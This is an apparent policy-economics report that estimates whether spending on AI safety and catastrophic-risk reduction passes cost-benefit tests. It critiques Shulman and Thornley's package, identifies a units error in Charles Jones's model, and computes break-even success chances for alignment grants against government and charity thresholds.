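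Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, and that it puts the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. If they also use the Department of Transportation's central VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. They don't adjust this larger ratio to exclude unborn Americans, but taking 80% of it gives about 16 for people alive today.

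They check the result by valuing life-years instead of lives. At $100,000 per QALY, with the 0.1-point cut and the 7% discount rate, the package is worth $412 billion, slightly more than it costs. At the older threshold of $50,000, it would be worth about $206 billion and fail the cost-benefit test, though they believe many of the individual measures would pass. The $412 billion again includes people not yet born. Without them, the value falls to about $330 billion, which is more than the itemised cost but less than the rounded one.

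### How much risk the package has to remove

The 0.1-point cut is the least secure number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and vary in everything we are unsure about, in proportion to the evidence. For example, if the evidence gives the Democrats a 55% chance of winning the next presidential election, they win it in 55% of these worlds. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more detail than they have room for.

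The thought experiment illustrates what a 0.1-point cut means, but it is not evidence that the package would achieve one. A reader who doubts the number can check it only against her own sense of how often these measures would prevent a catastrophe.

A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the 1.85% total risk, which seems a modest result to expect from $400 billion. The preferred estimate of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect of any programme in its first ten years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that their $250 billion would remove only 1% of the risk they were studying. If Shulman and Thornley's package also removed only 1%, the cut would be less than 0.02 points, and Americans alive today would get back about 24 cents per dollar. The comparison is rough, because much of this package is designed to stop the worst engineered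 pathogens and ordinary health systems are not. Even so, the fivefold difference between this cut and the 0.1-point one, both based on sympathetic analyses, shows how loosely the evidence constrains the estimate.

The last column of the table gives the break-even probability, which is the smallest cut in the chance of catastrophe at which the package's benefit to Americans alive today would equal its full $400 billion cost. Apart from the $517 billion, these figures were calculated for this report from Shulman and Thornley's inputs.

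| Value placed on life | Discount rate | Benefit of a 0.1-point cut | Benefit per dollar | Break-even cut (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSL of $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | $1.29 | 0.077 |
| VSL of $7 million | 3% | $756 billion | $1.89 | 0.053 |
| VSL of $11.8 million | 7% | $871 billion | $2.18 | 0.046 |
| VSL of $11.8 million | 3% | $1.27 trillion | $3.19 | 0.031 |
| $100,000 per QALY | 7% | $330 billion | $0.82 | 0.12 |
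| $50,000 per QALY | 7% | $165 billion | $0.41 | 0.24 |

On the VSL rows, the package can fall short of its target by between a quarter and two thirds and still pass. That margin would be reasonable for a road-safety programme with decades of accident data, but it is thin when the cut in risk is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Counting some omitted benefits would widen the margin. The largest of these is probably protection against disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people.

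The result also depends on which country pays. Britain has about 69 million people, so a 0.1-point cut would save about 38,000 of them in expectation. At the Treasury's £2 million per life and its 1.5% discount rate for health, that is worth about £66 billion, less than a quarter of what the package costs. A British package would not include an American wastewater network and could be cheaper. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost of measures that protect all of them, which could make a package worthwhile for each country even if it is too expensive for any of them alone.

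Recent work does little to settle whether the package is worth its cost to people alive now. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites Shulman and Thornley in support of using standard cost-benefit analysis, but its main model covers about the next million years and gives every future generation the same weight as this one.

### The $10 billion for AI

Even if the whole package passes a cost-benefit test, the AI spending might not pass on its own. The pandemic spending can be justified separately. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this would mean removing a fifth of a 1% annual risk, and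 the estimate doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. AI safety spending can't be justified in the same way, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen or how much safety research reduces the risk.

AI safety is cheap enough that a small cut in risk would justify the spending. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to Americans alive today, then $10 billion breaks even at a cut of about 0.0019 percentage points, or 1 in 52,000. Shulman and Thornley do not calculate this, but it follows directly from their figures. Ord's 10% risk from AI, spread evenly over the century, is about 1.05% per decade, so the money would have to remove about 1/540 of that decade's risk. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone rather than five people in nine, the break-even cut falls to about 1 in 93,000. Even if Britain alone paid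 the $10 billion, it would need a cut of only about 1 in 9,000.

Those are undemanding targets for a field with $10 billion to spend, but the analysis does not show that AI work would meet them. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut in risk for the package as a whole and do not say how much of it comes from AI safety. If we divide the 0.1 points in proportion to cost, the AI work would be worth about $16 billion to Americans alive today, a respectable return on $10 billion. If we divide it in proportion to Ord's risk estimates, AI work accounts for more than half of the cut and returns about 29 times its cost. If vaccines and wastewater monitoring account for the whole cut, the AI work returns nothing.

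Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes prevented this decade and spread Ord's risk estimate evenly over time, though they acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may come later. Their calculation therefore excludes the benefits of research that takes fifteen years to reduce risk, even though most people alive today would still be alive to benefit. If the danger comes sooner than an even spread implies, research could remove more risk this decade but would have less time to succeed.

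An average return over $10 billion is weak evidence of the return on any particular grant. Parson made the same objection to Posner. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, based on Ord's estimate for 2020. Their $10 billion would be at least ten times that rate, and they expect returns to diminish steeply as spending on catastrophe prevention grows. The first few hundred million dollars could easily be worth far more than they cost even if the last few hundred million were not worth spending. The field has also grown since 2020, so the most promising projects may already have funders, and a new grant is more likely to go to a project that other funders have passed over.

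## How much spending on AI safety does Charles Jones's model support?

The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much a country should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. On his central assumptions, it should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even if nobody values future generations. That figure seems to depend on a mistake with units. When the units match, the same assumptions support no spending, according to a calculation made for this report. They would support a great deal of spending if the risk were 5% instead of 1%, or if safety spending worked much better than Jones assumes.

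### The model

Shulman and Thornley assume their package cuts the risk by a fixed amount. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead makes the risk depend on spending, which lets him solve for the best amount to spend.

He imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. If she survives, the danger is over, and she can consume all her income for the rest of her life. She chooses her safety spending, x, to maximise

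u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

Here y is her income and u(y − x) is her well-being from consuming what she has left. δ(x) is the risk of extinction once she has spent x, and V is her well-being over the rest of her life if she survives. The factor β reduces the value of that later life by 1% for each year she has to wait. V covers only her own life, so future generations have no weight in the model.

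The risk falls with spending as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−αx</sup>.

If she spends nothing, the risk is δ<sub>0</sub>. Money can remove only a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly the money works. Jones's baseline has a starting risk of 1%, half of it removable. He sets α by assuming that a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. After a total of z years' worth of GDP, then,

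risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)<sup>z</sup>.

One year's GDP brings the risk down from 1% to 0.75%, and a second brings it down to 0.625%.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar does equal good whether she spends it on safety or on herself:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the well-being she loses by giving up another dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life she stands to lose. As she spends more, she gets poorer and misses each dollar more, while each dollar removes less risk than the one before, so there is usually a single best amount. But if she loses more than she gains from spending even the first dollar, she should spend nothing.

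Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumed in 2023 ($56,000). He then lowers this figure because the danger is ten years away. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left by then, so her life counts for $7.5 million. Discounting reduces that to about $6.8 million, or 122 years of average consumption.

### What Jones finds

At the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP a year lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones changes the assumptions one at a time, the best share of GDP to spend never falls below 5%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, for example, the best share is 8.3%.

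Nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn ones. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The danger could be five to twenty years away, and spending a year's GDP could remove up to 99% of the removable risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. It was zero in 33.1%, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

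The average rose to 20.7% when Jones allowed starting risks of up to 10%, and to 18.4% when he instead kept the lower range of risks but added some concern for future generations.

One of Jones's simpler arguments for taking such large numbers seriously is a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and he thinks the risk from AI is at least that large. But he admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison also doesn't show how much risk a dollar of AI safety spending would remove.

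The other argument uses a VSL of $10 million, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000), and spread over twenty years it is roughly 5% of GDP a year. The $100,000 is a reasonable estimate of the most we should pay per person to remove the whole risk. In Jones's baseline, however, spending can remove only half the risk, so safety spending can't be worth more than $50,000 a person.

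### A problem with the units

Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. So the supposedly best level of spending costs four times its benefit, and more than twice the $50,000 that removing all of the removable risk would be worth. If we count a year of GDP as $56,000 a person, the consumption figure Jones uses to value life, the total is still $88,000.

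The mistake is easiest to see in a rough formula that Jones uses to explain his results:

share of GDP to spend ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT).

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. Willingness to pay is the removable risk times the value of life, or 0.5% × 120 years of income, which comes to 60% of *one year's* GDP. With ξ at one half and T at ten, the second term is 20%. But that is 20% of *ten years'* GDP, because Jones measures spending as a share of the whole period. He subtracts one from the other and gets 40%.

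In matching units, 60% of one year's GDP is 6% of ten years' GDP. Subtracting 20% from 6% gives a negative number, so the best amount to spend is zero.

The rough formula is only an illustration, but the exact solution has the same problem. Putting the value of life into Jones's condition as 122, a number of years, reproduces his 15.8%. Since he measures spending against a ten-year income, the number should be 12.2. The return on the first dollar is then

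0.5% × ln 2 × 122 ≈ 0.42,

or 42 cents. (The first two terms give the rate at which the risk starts to fall for each year's income spent.) Even this is generous, because it costs a year's spending at $56,000. At $85,000, the first dollar returns 28 cents.

The table shows the same calculation for each case Jones reports. The middle column contains his results, and the last column was calculated for this report.

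| Assumptions | Best share of GDP a year, according to Jones | Return on the first dollar, with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
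| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Danger five years away | 16.9% | $0.52 |
| Danger twenty years away | 10.2% | $0.26 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $1.55 |

The first dollar pays for itself only in the last row, where Jones adds as many future people as there are people alive now and values each future life at twice the value of an average living American's. Optimal spending is then about 5% of GDP. With the units corrected, Jones's baseline therefore justifies spending only if future people count, although he presents his model as evidence that selfish concern for our own lives is enough to justify large spending.

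Matching the units also raises the share of simulations in which the best amount to spend is zero, from a third to about 85%. (With Jones's original units, the same method gives the 33% he reports.) If the starting risk can be as high as 10%, the share is about half.

One way to defend the 15.8% is to read it as a share of a single year's income. Lashkari, who discussed the paper at a conference, multiplies it by $86,000, which would make the cost about $14,000 a person. (The conference slides are dated 2023, evidently by mistake, since they discuss a 2025 paper.) A cut in risk worth $33,000 would be a good buy at that price. But this reading requires safety spending to be ten times as effective as Jones assumes, so that a full year's GDP would remove 99.9% of the removable risk instead of half. If it were that effective, the corrected model would support spending about 2% of GDP a year for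 ten years.

Jones doesn't seem to intend this reading. In his August 2025 slides, he states that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and he reports the same results as in the paper. The abstract of the published chapter still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Jones repeated that figure, more than $310 billion a year, in an interview for a Stanford article by Gilson (2026).

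The August slides end with a more modest claim, that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. At the baseline, even this smaller amount isn't justified, because the first dollar already loses money.

### How the conclusion could still be right

Several changes to the assumptions would make some spending worthwhile. With everything else at the baseline, any one of these is enough:

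- a starting risk above about 2.4%;
- a life worth more than about $24 million;
- safety spending that removes half of the removable risk for less than about five months' GDP.

The first is quite possible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a starting risk of 5%, the corrected model supports spending 8.3% of GDP a year. At 10%, it supports 15.8%, the same as Jones's original answer, because his mistake has the same effect as multiplying the risk by ten.

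Whether the model supports any spending depends heavily on whether we believe the survey. Lashkari cautions that people tend to overstate small probabilities, give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind, and answer differently depending on how a question is worded. Lashkari also quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the survey's questions took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. These are reasons to distrust the 5%, but they don't tell us the right number. Toby Ord's estimate for AI, spread evenly over time, is about 1% per decade, and at that level the corrected baseline supports no spending.

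The survey answers may also include catastrophes that people survive, such as Lashkari's examples of extreme concentration of power and the loss of meaningful work. Jones's calculation counts only lives lost. If people survive in half of the cases that make up a 5% risk, the risk relevant to his calculation is 2.5%, barely above the threshold.

A higher value of life seems less likely to be enough on its own. The American health department's highest value is $21.5 million, short of the $24 million needed. But AI might make people richer or help them live longer, which Jones notes would make survival more valuable than he assumes.

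The effectiveness of safety spending is the most uncertain of the three. Jones makes an assumption about what the United States could achieve by spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion. Nobody has ever spent on that scale, and even if his guess were right, we could infer very little from it about what the first billion dollars could do. To estimate the effect of smaller sums, he chooses a curve on which each extra dollar removes the same small fraction of the remaining removable risk. If the best opportunities are much better than the rest, as Shulman and Thornley expect, the first billion could remove far more risk than the curve implies.

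Suppose that a single $100 billion programme reduced the risk by one in 10,000. At $6.8 million for each of 340 million Americans, that reduction would be worth about $230 billion, more than twice the programme's cost. The programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about one in 23,000. This calculation doesn't use Jones's curve, so the units problem doesn't affect it. His $100 billion therefore looks quite reasonable, provided that somebody can find projects that reduce the risk by that much.

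Jones's larger recommendation, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years, would cost about $8,500 a person. It would break even if it cut the risk by an eighth of a percentage point, but on his curve it would cut the risk by only about a quarter of that.

### What would the money buy?

Jones ends his July 2025 slides by asking what evidence there is that spending on mitigation works. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) had the same question after reading a summary of his paper. The commenter also doubted that the effect would always be positive, since many people working to reduce AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. Jones's risk function assumes that more spending can only lower the risk. A funder who thought that a research agenda might speed up dangerous systems would have to subtract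 that harm from the agenda's expected benefit, and even the first dollar could then do more harm than good.

During Covid, governments knew what the disease did to individual people, and the cost of staying at home was fairly clear. Lashkari points out that the danger from AI is more speculative and that it is less obvious what society would be investing in. A large budget might pay for alignment research, outside testing of AI systems, or monitoring of people who could misuse them. Jones's model combines all of these into x, although there is no reason to expect the same return from each.

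Safety spending is also hard to separate from the pace of AI development. Lashkari notes that most of the measures in one prominent list of proposals would affect how AI companies build their systems. If a government makes a company test a model for six months before release, the main loss is the delay to any benefits from the model, and a safety budget doesn't include that loss. Jones takes income growth as given and asks only how much income to spend on safety. His earlier paper (2024) asks how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

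This matters less for a small research team, because a $10 million grant for a mathematical theory of AI behaviour does not slow anyone down. But the theory prevents a catastrophe only if developers use it, and they may refuse if it makes their systems slower or more expensive. If the government had to force them to use it, the cost would be much more than $10 million.

In Jones's model, the typical person also chooses her spending only once, then waits ten years to find out whether she survives. In practice, governments will learn more about the danger as AI improves, and Lashkari suggests a model in which they revise their decisions as they learn. Being able to revise could favour waiting, because some early spending will turn out to have been unnecessary. It could also favour starting research now if the research takes many years or helps show how large the risk is. Jones's calculation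 can't distinguish these cases, which matters for a speculative agenda whose first results might be a decade away.

### Larger estimates and smaller budgets

Other economists also think societies should spend much more. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a forum post summarising a 2025 paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reports that a "representative individual" would devote "really massive" resources to reducing the risk of extinction. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) In some cases, she would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

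The representative individual in Jones's baseline is a mortal person who cares about her own remaining years. In many models of economic growth, however, "representative individual" means a family that continues forever, whose welfare includes that of descendants who have not been born. A planner who counts those descendants would spend more to prevent extinction, for the same reason a longtermist would. "Massive" spending is therefore evidence about what is at stake for people alive today only if the model's individual is mortal and selfish.

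In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers restated Jones's argument for a general audience in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. He discloses that Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at the AI company Anthropic, and that Jones wrote the papers before he moved. Wolfers compares AI safety with airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. That is far less than the roughly $10 million the government is willing to pay to save a life. He concludes that the United States should spend much more on AI safety.

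Airbags illustrate the value of a statistical life well, but we can tell they pass the test because we have a fairly good idea of how many people they save. If they saved 500 people a year instead of 5,000, they would cost $12 million a life and would probably fail. Nobody has a comparable count of the lives AI safety work would save. In a follow-up, Wolfers argues that the trillions of dollars invested in AI are small compared with the stakes, which he thinks could run to quintillions. This is a good reason not to let investors' losses decide the question.

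Governments spend much less on another extinction risk than the VSL would suggest. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on detecting and deflecting asteroids halved the risk of a devastating strike. This cut the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, at about $750,000 per American life saved. She assumes that any asteroid big enough to destroy a city would kill everyone in the US if it landed there. If we count only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, the cost rises to about $1.2 million per life, which is still well below the VSL.

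This looks like a bargain, and the country should have bought more if more was available at a similar price. But Chevalier is interested in what it implies about people's willingness to pay. Perhaps they don't think extinction is as bad as the sum of individual deaths. Or perhaps they do, but find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster. The second explanation fits a survey she cites, in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

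Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but she doubts that governments will spend what he recommends. A country that pays for alignment research protects everyone else too, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Limits on AI development create an even harder problem, because a country that ignores them could gain economically while the others comply.

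## How likely must a long-shot agenda be to succeed before it pays?

On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $10 million project is worth its cost to Americans alive today if it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 52 million. A research team might need only a 1-in-5,200 chance of success to achieve that reduction. A donor who could buy bednets instead should want a chance of about 1 in 410, even if she counts the benefits to everyone alive worldwide.

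### The break-even cut

For a project of any size,

break-even cut = cost ÷ (people counted × share killed × value per life × discount factor).

The part in brackets is the value of avoiding a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain. Shulman and Thornley value a cut of 0.1 percentage points at $517 billion to Americans alive today. A cut of 100 points is a thousand times larger, which makes $517 trillion, and

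$10 million ÷ $517 trillion ≈ 1 in 52 million.

Shulman and Thornley do this calculation only for their $400 billion package. The arithmetic for single projects, here and below, is this report's own.

In terms of lives, the project has to save just under three Americans alive today in expectation.

Other reasonable inputs raise or lower the break-even cut by a small factor. If the catastrophe would kill everyone instead of five people in nine, the break-even cut falls to 1 in 93 million. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, instead of $7 million and 7%, it falls to 1 in 127 million. If the research takes twenty years to protect anyone instead of ten, it rises to about 1 in 26 million, even before allowing for deaths from other causes in the meantime.

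### Four guesses instead of one

A funder has no way to judge directly whether a new theory of agents would cut the risk by 1 in 52 million. She can make more progress by splitting the cut into four factors:

cut in risk = R × P × S × U.

- R is the risk that misaligned AI causes a global catastrophe if she doesn't fund the project.
- P is the chance that the agenda succeeds.
- S is the share of the risk that a successful result would remove if AI developers used it.
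- U is the chance that developers use the result and that nobody else would have found it in time.

For the team that wants $10 million for a mathematical theory of AI behaviour, suppose R is 1%, S is 10% and U is 10%. These multiply to 1 in 10,000, so the team needs at least a 1 in 5,200 chance of success.

In 52 million imagined versions of the next decade, misaligned AI causes a catastrophe in 520,000. The theory succeeds in 100 of those, and in 10 of the 100 it would be good enough to prevent the catastrophe. In one of those 10, developers use the theory and would not have had it without the $10 million. On these figures the money is well spent, even though it makes a difference in only one of the 52 million versions.

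Because the factors multiply, the chance of success a team needs rises tenfold for each of R, S and U that is ten times smaller than estimated. If one is, the team needs a 1-in-520 chance. If two are, it needs 1 in 52, and if all three are, it needs 19%, which many supporters of long-shot agendas would not claim. A team with a 1% chance of success would therefore still have a high enough chance if one factor were ten times smaller, but not if two were.

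The example values could be too high or too low. An R of 1% is close to Toby Ord's estimate for AI if that estimate is spread evenly over the century. An S of 10% is pessimistic for a long-shot agenda, which by definition would remove much of the risk if it worked. If S is 50%, the team needs only a 1-in-26,000 chance of success.

U is easy to overestimate because it requires both that developers would use the theory and that nobody else would have found it in time. If the first has a 30% chance and the second a one-in-three chance, U is only 10%. Adoption has been difficult so far. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Timaeus, a research group, recently founded Resolution, a large non-profit that works on alignment theory and related experiments. They write that several non-profits already pursue alignment theory, but none has yet affected deep learning at the scale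 of the most advanced systems. The founders are making the case for a new organisation, so they have some reason to stress the failures of the old ones. Even so, a funder who assumes that developers will adopt any good theory should explain why adoption will be easier than it has been.

A project may also produce a theory that other researchers would have found later. If they would have found it two years later, and the 1% risk is spread evenly over the decade, only a fifth of the risk falls in those two years, so the project accounts for at most a fifth of the protection.

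### Guesses that depend on one another

Multiplying four separate guesses gives the right answer only if the factors are independent, and they probably aren't. An agenda is more likely to succeed if alignment turns out to be easy, but in that case the danger was smaller to begin with.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk is 0.2% and the agenda has a 0.19% chance of success. If it is hard, the risk is 1.8% and the chance of success is 0.01%. On average, the risk is 1% and the chance of success is 0.1%, so a funder who multiplies the averages estimates the benefit at 1 in 100,000. If she instead multiplies within each case and then averages the results, she gets about 1 in 357,000. Multiplying the averages overstates the benefit more than threefold, even before she accounts for other researchers,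 who would also be more likely to solve an easy problem.

The dependence can also favour unusual research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) gives as one reason to fund researchers outside the company that conceptual work that doesn't depend on today's dominant methods becomes especially important if those methods don't scale as expected. Such a theory might be useless in most futures but still be available in the most dangerous ones. The funder should therefore estimate the chance of success *given that ordinary methods would fail*, which could be higher or lower than the overall chance.

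The formula must also use the net cut in risk, after subtracting any harm. With R, S and U as before, a team with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million, five times what the government threshold requires. Suppose the same research also has a 1% chance of speeding up the development of dangerous systems, which would raise the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 1.001%. The expected harm is also 1 in 10 million, which cancels the benefit. When such a small cut in risk is enough for a project to pass the threshold, a very small chance of harm is enough to make it fail, so a funder should spend about as much effort looking for ways the research could backfire as for ways it could work.

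### The charity threshold

The calculations so far use the government threshold, which allows a project to cost up to the VSL for each life it saves in expectation. A philanthropist can save lives for much less. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), a charity evaluator's list of its recommendations, estimates what the grants it directed in 2022–2024 cost per life saved:

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
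|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $4,500 |
| Nets to prevent malaria | $5,500 |

At $5,000 a life, $10 million saves 2,000 people. An alignment project that might save any of the world's 8.2 billion people matches that if

cut in risk = 2,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 4.1 million.

With the same R, S and U as before, the team now needs a success chance of 0.24%, or about 1 in 410.

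This threshold is nearly 13 times stricter than the government's, even though the philanthropist counts about 25 times as many people. Counting more people lowers the required chance of success, but she will pay only $5,000 per life instead of $7 million, which is 1,400 times less. If she counted only Americans at $5,000 per life, the team would need about a 6% chance of success.

| Values of R, S and U | Success chance needed: government threshold | Success chance needed: charity threshold |
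|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 10% | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 410 |
| One of them ten times smaller | 1 in 520 | 1 in 41 |
| Two of them ten times smaller | 1 in 52 | 24% |
| All three ten times smaller | 19% | More than 100% |

In the bottom right cell, the project fails the charity threshold even if the researchers are certain to succeed.

The charity column favors the project because it assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone and doesn't discount lives saved in ten years' time. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions about both, the required cut rises to 1 in 1.2 million and the required success chance to nearly 0.9%. The children saved by GiveWell's charities also have more years ahead of them than the average person alive today.

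A threshold based on years of life accounts for this last difference. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives the one that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now applies to its health grants, which must save a year of healthy life for about every $100. If the average person alive has 32.5 years left, according to one forum estimate, and we treat all those years as healthy, the threshold allows about $3,250 per life saved from catastrophe. The $10 million project must then cut the risk by about 1 in 2.7 million, which requires a 0.38% chance of success.

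The charity threshold is falling as more money arrives. Until July 2026, Coefficient Giving required twice as much benefit per dollar from its health grants as it does now, and GiveWell has lowered its bar this year from 8 to 6 in its units. If the cost of saving a life rises in proportion to GiveWell's change, $5,000 becomes about $6,700, and the alignment project needs a success chance of 0.18% instead of 0.24%. Speculative research could fail this year's threshold and pass next year's without anyone making progress on it.

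A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* used the same price gap to challenge Charles Jones's case for safety spending. A VSL of $10 million is about 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities spend to save a life, so the commenter concluded that the same money would save far more lives in global health. But $10 million is the most a government would pay to save a life, and safety research might save lives for much less. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a project that cuts the risk by exactly 1 in 52 million saves about 160 people worldwide at a cost of $63,000 each, which is far less than an American regulator would pay but far more than GiveWell's charities spend.

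The post's author replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who use the VSL anyway. This seems right, so a grant can pass one threshold and fail the other without the two contradicting each other. If a team has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success and the other factors are 1%, 10% and 10%, an American agency would serve its citizens by funding it, but a philanthropist who counts only present people would save more of them by buying nets.

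### What a large funder's last dollar buys

A philanthropist who has already decided to work on catastrophic risk may want to compare a grant with her other options in that field. Open Philanthropy tried to estimate the value of its last dollar, meaning the least valuable grant it would make before its money ran out. A funder should turn down a proposal that does less good than that and keep the money for later.

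In a 2021 interview, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that reducing catastrophic risk costs roughly $200 trillion per world saved. At that rate, $20 billion would cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point.

To compare it with GiveWell's figures, we have to decide how many lives to count as saved when an existential catastrophe is prevented. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, wondered whether preventing one was like preventing 7 billion premature deaths or some vastly larger number. He called this an even trickier version of a problem in which changing the estimate of one unknown number can shift all the money from one cause to another.

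If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, $200 trillion per world is about $24,000 per life. At that rate, $10 million cuts the risk by 1 in 20 million. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, each dollar spent brings Americans alive today about $2.60 in benefits, which comfortably passes the government threshold but misses the charity threshold by a factor of about five. So for a funder like this one, the number of future people who count could decide whether the last dollar should go to catastrophic risk or to bednets.

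The figure has serious limits as a benchmark for alignment research. Cotra was estimating the value of research and development that would speed up responses to new pathogens, and AI safety work would have to be only five times better than that to match GiveWell's charities. She also meant her estimate to be conservative. If the funder's last dollar actually does more good than she estimated, a new grant can beat the estimate and still do less good than what the funder would otherwise buy.

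A participant in an online discussion of such figures was more optimistic, expecting the next $10 billion to reduce existential risk by about 1% and later money to do much less. If this means one percentage point, it comes to roughly $120 per present life, 200 times cheaper than Cotra's rate and 40 times cheaper than GiveWell's charities. Neither this guess nor Cotra's rate is based on a record of catastrophes prevented, and the same grant could look better or worse than GiveWell's charities depending on which is used.

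Budgets have also changed since 2021. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It also plans to give $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations that year, so the two can be compared directly. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion for global health would save 200,000 people. The same amount spent on AI safety would save as many people alive today if it cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 41,000. If misaligned AI poses a 1% risk of extinction, the spending would have to remove about 1/410 of that risk.

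### Two British programmes

If we use the UK Treasury's £2 million per life and 1.5% discount rate, and keep the other assumptions from the US calculation, the part in brackets comes to about £53 trillion for people now living in Britain.

The Alignment Project is a research fund run by UK AISI with governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the government announced plans for a second round. UK AISI has since closed applications and thinks a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

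To be worth £27 million to people now living in Britain, the fund must cut the risk by about 1 in 2 million. If R, S and U are again 1%, 10% and 10%, the fund must have about a 1-in-200 chance of producing a success. Spread evenly over 60 projects, that is roughly 1 in 12,000 each. UK AISI received more than 800 applications and invited 101 applicants to submit full applications, so it had some choice, although choosing well is difficult when nobody knows which ideas will work. The largest grants, at £1 million, must each cut the risk by about 1 in 53 million, almost exactly the American figure for a $10 million project.

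The protection needed to break even also depends on who pays. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, so British taxpayers need less protection than this to get their money's worth. But if OpenAI would otherwise have spent the money on equally good alignment research, the world gained nothing from moving it. A philanthropist who counts everyone should use the full £27 million as the cost.

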